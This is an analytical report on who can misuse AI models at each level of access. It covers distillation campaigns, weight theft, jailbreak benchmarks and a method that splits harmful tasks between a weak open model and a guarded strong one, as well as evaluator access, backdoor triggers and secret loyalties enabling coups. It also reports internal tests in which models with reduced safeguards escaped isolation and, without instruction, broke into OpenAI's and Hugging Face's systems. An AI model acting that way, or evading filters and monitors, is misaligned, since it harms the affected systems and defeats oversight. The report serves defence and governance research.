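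Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond.

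| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |

The Alibaba campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each had about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a developer checking accounts one at a time might see nothing unusual. Anthropic says it detects these campaigns by looking for similar requests across many coordinated accounts.

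The ability to ban accounts is one of the main advantages of hosting a model, but bans work poorly against an organisation of this size. Anthropic describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one, and a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

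#### How good is the evidence?

In September 2026, three US security agencies made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

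The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic only released that model in September 2025. This could be a simple mistake in the dates, and the general accusation doesn't depend on it. According to the policy journal Just Security, OpenAI had separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

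American companies and agencies have an interest in making Chinese competitors look dependent on them, so evidence from Chinese documents is especially useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 such documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

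China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry says distillation is a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (CNA, 2026).

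The ministry is right that the technique is common, and both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that it can be legitimate. They object to the fraudulent accounts and the breaches of terms of use and regional restrictions. This dispute matters for law and trade but much less for the access view, because a customer who distilled a model with the developer's full permission would also start with prompt access and end up with weights of their own.

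#### From a closed model to a public one

Distillation on this scale is beyond an individual misuser. The distiller needs a capable model to train, a lot of computing power and enough accounts to collect the data. Anthropic says that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. The new model also learns only from the answers the distiller collected, so it isn't a copy of the original. In the campaigns Anthropic describes, those answers were mostly about coding, reasoning and tool use.

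An individual can benefit later if the company publishes its model's weights. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By November, Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a later model in the same series. Fable 5 was one of the two hosted models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but some of its abilities may still have reached the public. It is unclear how much of the Kimi models' ability came from Claude rather than Moonshot's own work.

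#### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Distillation doesn't copy filters or account bans, because they are separate from the model and a distiller collects only the model's answers. The new model could learn to refuse if the training data included enough refusals, but a company that wants useful data has little reason to keep them. The data will also lack most of the dangerous answers that the stronger model refused to give. Distillation therefore passes on general ability better than specific forbidden knowledge, though a more able model can make better use of whatever it learned elsewhere.

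Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their safeguards, but gives no measurement. Tests of models from the accused companies are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused direct requests, but almost any of the jailbreaks described earlier worked on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that, according to Z.ai, the company had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

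These tests can't show whether distillation is the cause, because a company can do safety training well or badly on any model, distilled or not. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without the distilled answers, then compare how often each version refuses.

Developers can try to make their answers less useful for training. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. False alarms are again a problem, because an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also want developers and cloud companies to compare what they see, since the campaigns spread their requests over several providers.

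### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets more than someone who distills the model. The weights include everything the model learned, including what it would refuse to output, and might come from a version the developer never released. This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat thieves as being in the same position as the model's designers. The leaks of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion are weak evidence about how easy it would be to steal weights, because Meta had already sent LLaMA to outsiders and Stability AI was about to publish Stable Diffusion. The leading closed developers do neither with their best models.

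*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, ranging from hacking to bribing employees. It also sets out five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations to companies include keeping the weights in fewer places and letting fewer people reach them. This advice applies the access view to a company's own staff and computers.

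The size of the file that holds a model's weights gives a developer some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. If the servers could send out only one megabyte per second (an invented limit), copying the file would take over 11 days, and the developer might notice in that time. A limit on the servers doesn't help against an insider who can carry out a disk.

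A criminal who stole a leading model would still need expensive hardware to run it and people who knew how to use it, while a state could supply both. Theft is therefore most worrying as a way for governments to get a rival's best model, unless the thief publishes the weights for anyone to download. Distillation may make theft less tempting, since a company can get part of what it wants without stealing the weights.

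### Using a weak model and a strong one together

Attacks that people develop on open models sometimes also work on closed ones, so having the weights of one model can help someone who can only prompt another.

A misuser can also divide a task between a weak open model and a strong hosted one. The weak model has no safeguards and will attempt anything, but it may lack the knowledge the task requires. The strong model has that knowledge but refuses harmful requests. The misuser therefore gives the strong model only the parts of the task that look harmless and uses the weak model to put the results together. This can complete a task that neither model would complete alone, without retraining or steering the strong model.

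Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test to measure this danger and possible defences against it. They define misuse uplift as

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that a person completes with the strong model's help, and r(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model already succeeds 80% of the time, the strong one can add at most 20 points. The tasks therefore have to be too hard for the weak model, or the test will show little uplift however much the strong model helps.

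Good test questions were rare because each had to be one that weak models got wrong, a guarded model refused, and strong models could answer when they did not refuse. From 4,800 candidates, the team kept 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions. The table shows the share of the biology questions that each model answered correctly. The middle column gives the best result from four kinds of jailbreak, and the last column gives the result of the team's improved combined attack, which used a weak model with 7 billion weights.

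| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The combination made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which resisted the ordinary jailbreaks best. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, the combination did slightly worse than a jailbreak. This makes sense because splitting up a task loses some information, and a misuser gains from it only if the model would otherwise refuse.

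The GPT-5 result is less dramatic than it looks. Brown and colleagues adapted the questions from a four-option test, so guessing gets about 25% right, and the uplift was roughly 26 points. Answering fifty multiple-choice questions is also very different from carrying out a real attack. The team counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, and nobody checked the answers in a laboratory.

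#### Catching the user instead of the prompt

The team also tested how well a filter could recognise these requests. They measured the probability that it would rate a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An existing filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. After the team trained it on examples of both, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Divided tasks are hard to catch because each request looks ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email does.

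However, a host can look at a user's whole history. In the team's best defence, the host saves each user's most suspicious requests from across conversations and has a language model read them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. It takes only one extra call to a model. But a user who hid a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones could still cause many more false alarms.

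This defence depends on the host knowing which requests come from the same person. In the distillation campaigns, one organisation looked like thousands of customers. Few individuals could manage that, but a person might still spread a small task over several accounts or companies. The end-user labels that Google introduced for resellers in November address part of this problem, but only on Google's own service.

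The weak models available to misusers have also become much stronger since 2025. The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so r(weak) has risen and a misuser needs a guarded model for fewer tasks. Combining models mainly extends what a misuser can do in the months before open models catch up.

### What access have real offenders used?

Publicly documented cases mostly involve people who could only send prompts. In January 2025, a person set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT questions. The attack left one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues point out that the attacker never directly asked how to build a bomb, but did ask whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In another case, fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every stage, for example to write cover letters and answer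 interview questions.

Neither case required a jailbreak in the usual sense. Each harmful project consisted of innocent-looking requests, which Brown and colleagues say is typical of the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic described in reports from 2025. One of those reports covers what Anthropic called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The distillers of 2026 also used prompts, which they sent from fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions on who could send them.

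Images are an important exception. As described earlier, altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Many of the people who used them probably relied on weights that someone else had retrained.

The public record is biased toward hosted models because a developer can report only what it sees on its own servers. If someone planned the same bombing with a downloaded model, no company would have a log of the questions. Police might find the model on a seized computer, but only after they had a suspect.

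This makes it hard to interpret the lack of known attacks with open models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran in private.

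Governments don't seem to be waiting for such a case. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning people.

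### The differences that remain

When a model's weights are public, what a person can do with it depends mainly on the highest level of access reached by anyone willing to share their results, rather than on the person's own level. Thousands of altered models are already available, so a chat user with no technical skill can get most of the benefit of removing a model's refusals without changing the weights. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models privately.

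When a closed model's weights are secure, people's level of access still limits what they can do with it. Nobody outside the company can produce an altered copy to pass around, and someone who distills the model gets an imitation that takes time and money to train. Anyone who wants the newest model's help must find prompts that get it to comply, or get the help piece by piece to avoid refusals.

The other difference is that a hosted model's users leave traces. Anthropic followed some of DeepSeek's fraudulent accounts back to individual researchers.

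## Vetted users, evaluators and the developers themselves

A person's identity is part of their access, because two people who can only send prompts may get very different help from the same weights if the developer knows who they are. During 2026, leading companies began giving the public a model with strict safeguards and selected organisations a version with fewer.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

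In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, through Project Glasswing. The group later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Mythos 5 answers cybersecurity requests itself.

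Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. Removing safeguards one field at a time is sensible because it limits what an approved person, or anyone who steals their account, can misuse.

Vetting helps with requests that a filter can't classify from the text alone. It works only if the developer approves the right organisations and only authorised people use their accounts. Anthropic says what kinds of organisation it accepts, but not how it checks them or their employees. It keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, which helps it investigate attacks spread over many requests.

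To extend the earlier invented example, suppose 300 organisations each give 50 employees a model with no safeguards. If one person in a million is malicious, and those in this group always succeed, these 15,000 people cause 0.015 expected misuses, compared with 2 for the 100 million chat users. The vetted group does more total harm only if each of its successes is over 133 times as damaging as a chat user's. But hackers have a good reason to target these accounts, and a single stolen one would raise the group's expected misuses to about 1.

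### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks for Fable 5. Before the launch, a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find flaws produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Soon after the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

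Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get around their safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

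Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set out in law.

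Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company went on to test eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Working with the government, Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

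On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, including over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The tests on other models are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. They are less informative about whether a similar jailbreak might have unlocked something worse. A government that has just learned of one way past a powerful model's filters may reasonably want time to find out. It is harder to judge whether this justified suspending the model, because most of the detailed public account comes from Anthropic.

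### Barring people because of a flaw in a filter

A jailbreak requires only prompts, so anyone with an account could have used Amazon's technique. The government responded by excluding people based on nationality, which poorly predicts whether someone will misuse a model. If Anthropic could have enforced the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not have.

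Ordering the suspension of Mythos 5 made even less sense as a response to this jailbreak. Its approved users already had a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, so they didn't need a way around them. The suspension took a defensive tool away from people Anthropic had already vetted. The government may have worried about which foreigners could use such a strong model, but that is a separate problem from a weakness in Fable 5's filters.

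Suspending access worked as an emergency measure because Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours and then had time to fix the filter. The lasting repair was to the safeguards, and the public then got the model back without nationality checks. A shared severity scale, like the one described earlier, might help officials decide which jailbreaks justify suspending access.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to be able to check users' nationality. Such checks would make it easier to enforce a future order without cutting off every user, but they wouldn't make nationality a better test of intent.

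### GPT-5.6 and approval by name

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before offering them to the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government requested the limited release, and the company told it who the partners were. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 names. If the government approved the names rather than only receiving a list, it decided which companies got the newest tools.

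The partners also had access to versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. But unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI initially kept even the fully safeguarded version from the public. The company called this a short-term step that shouldn't become the default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. For the longer term, OpenAI is working on access that depends on the risk posed by each customer, user or task.

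*AISN #76*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, predicted that government involvement would become normal for the leading developers. It cited a report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approval process, with important roles for CAISI and the National Security Agency. Anthropic has separately promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

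A predictable process would be better than an order that takes effect immediately on a Friday evening. It would also give officials regular influence over who can use the best models, so it matters whether companies can appeal and whether officials publish their reasons.

### What evaluators need, and what they could take

Restricting access to a model protects the public only if somebody knows what the model can do. Outside evaluators therefore have a claim to more access than ordinary users, because prompting alone may miss a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw.

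Suppose someone has trained a model to drop its refusals whenever a prompt contains a secret five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible phrases. An evaluator testing a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. Evaluators can search more efficiently than this, but Charnock and colleagues think hidden triggers remain very hard to find by prompting alone, even with the full training data. Examining the model's internals gives evaluators other ways to find them.

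A malicious evaluator with deeper access could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Careless evaluators could leak the jailbreaks they found or unintentionally pass one company's methods to a competitor. Evaluators could also learn enough from a model's internals to reconstruct part of it.

To see why, suppose one unit in a layer multiplies its two inputs by weights a and b and adds the results. An evaluator who can read the activations sees that the inputs (1, 2) produce 8 and the inputs (2, 1) produce 7. This gives two equations:

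a + 2b = 8

2a + b = 7

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3, so the weights can be worked out from the activations. Gradients, which measure how much an output changes when something else changes slightly, can reveal them more directly. Here, raising the first input by 1 raises the output by a, so the gradient for that input is a. Real models are far harder to reconstruct because they have billions of weights and more complicated layers. But Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such information to recover internal parameters, and note that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture.

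The paper's three levels of access also cover how much evaluators learn about the model and how long they have to test it.

| Level | Suggested use | Information for evaluators | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Minor updates and low-risk new models | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Significant jumps in capability | Also the developer's test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
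| AL3 | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluators' results | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators have often had much less time than this. For example, Apollo Research and the UK institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can look for obvious problems but have little chance to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

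To make deeper access safer, Charnock and colleagues propose several kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** Evaluators work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts expire automatically, show them only what they need, and record what they do.
- **Legal:** Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and agree in advance on what they may do.
- **Physical:** Evaluators go through background screening and read the most sensitive material in a secure room at the company.

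Other industries use many of these measures when they let auditors see trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could safely offer AL2 now. They are more cautious about AL3, which might become easier to offer with tools that let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its confidential parts. Existing tools work poorly on very large computations, and some require all parties to be online at once.

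The case for AL2 is convincing because OpenAI has already let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities. For AL3, the evidence comes mostly from open models and other industries. A small trial on the developer's premises, with a cap on how many activations evaluators could export, would be a reasonable way to test the safeguards.

### When the designers are the danger

An evaluator needs permission to open up a model, but its designers can apply every technique described so far whenever they like.

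#### Their own aims

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe how this might happen.

People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their support. A similar check exists inside AI companies, where an executive who wanted to misuse a model would need engineers to retrain it, and one of them might object or tell a journalist. That check weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work.

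The report also warns that senior people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons. They could use it to build up power before attempting a coup. Friederich has a similar worry about the few people with full access to a closed model. Vetted release can reduce misuse by the public while making this problem worse, particularly if the most powerful model stays with the developer and a few approved partners for a long time. A delay of a few weeks, as with GPT-5.6, gives them much less of an advantage.

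#### Coercion

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a malevolent government, corporation or dictator could force a model's designers to retrain it for harmful ends, even if the designers themselves mean no harm.

Governments can already pressure developers. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Bove, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei later resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, before the government imposed export controls.

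Neither dispute shows anyone forcing a developer to build a system for a coup, and officials would say they were acting for national security. Anthropic was able to refuse, but refusing can be expensive, especially for a company that relies on federal contracts and plans to go public. If developers also need the government's agreement for each major release, officials will have more ways to punish a refusal.

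#### A secretly altered model

Designers could also train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone else. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty and give the example of military robots that pass every security test but later carry out a coup. The soldiers who deployed the robots would not need to join the plot or even know about it.

Researchers have already built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a secret trigger, but a secret loyalty would have to be far more sophisticated, since the model would need to recognise a good opportunity and pursue a long plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an AGI trained to resist misuse might not know it had a hidden trigger, and so might be unable to guard against it.

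These scenarios mostly concern systems more capable than today's, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative. The scenarios are still worth planning for, because the people who would benefit from a lack of checks are best placed to stop others from adding them later.

### Checks on designers

Davidson and colleagues want companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. These measures protect against different people, and some do little to restrain a company's own leaders.

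#### Internal access limits

The term "designers" covers people who don't all need the same access, so a developer could apply the levels of access inside the company as well as outside it. Most employees could use the same safeguarded model as the public, while a small team handled the weights and nobody could retrain a model without a second person's approval. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 refused harmful requests even from its designers. These refusals limit misuse by an employee who can only send prompts, but they don't stop one who can retrain the model.

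Some employees need model versions with fewer safeguards, for example to measure how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a set of internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation controls, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A malicious insider might do worse with such a model, since they could choose the target and would probably know how the controls worked.

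#### Logging

A record of who used which model, and what they changed, would make it riskier for an employee to act alone. OpenAI monitors most internal use of its models, but monitoring for one danger may miss another. The outline of its November 2026 account of managing risk lists misuse under external deployment, while the heading for internal deployment covers testing alignment and monitoring the model's behavior. A monitor that looks for disobedience might not flag an AI system that perfectly follows a malicious executive's instructions.

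Executives may also control the logs. A copy held by an outside body, or by a board committee with its own technical staff, would be harder for them to alter.

The tests of jailbreaks, fine-tuning and open weights in earlier sections all measured what outsiders could do, so they show little about how often a developer's internal controls would stop its own staff. Companies could learn more by asking trusted employees to try to misuse a model or plant a harmless secret loyalty in one, without warning the people who run the controls.

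#### Outside audit

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would need something close to AL3 to examine the model's internals and check who inside the company can alter it. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to limit that access, but a dishonest developer could use the same reasons as an excuse to keep auditors out. This supports the mandatory assessments that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour.

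An audit also covers only one version of a model. The developer could retrain it the next day, so the auditors would need to check that the developer was running the same weights they had examined, and audit the model again after major updates.

#### Published rules

If a company publishes the rules its model should follow, outsiders can test whether the model follows them, and employees can recognise an order to break them. A rule against helping anyone seize power unlawfully would be most useful if it explicitly covered the company's executives. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want companies to publish enough about how they train their models to show how they balance their own interests against those of users and everyone else.

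Some published frameworks focus on other dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These categories classify harms by type, not by who causes them, so they could apply to an insider, but they don't easily fit a quiet takeover by a company's own leadership.

Someone also has to enforce the rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This is a reasonable way to settle honest disagreements about risk, but if the leaders themselves are the risk, only the board committee is above them, and it would have to learn what they were doing in time to act.

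#### More than one developer

Competition may provide a check that no single company controls. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model wouldn't affect every system. For this to work, the rival models would need to be close in ability and their developers independent of whoever was trying to take control.
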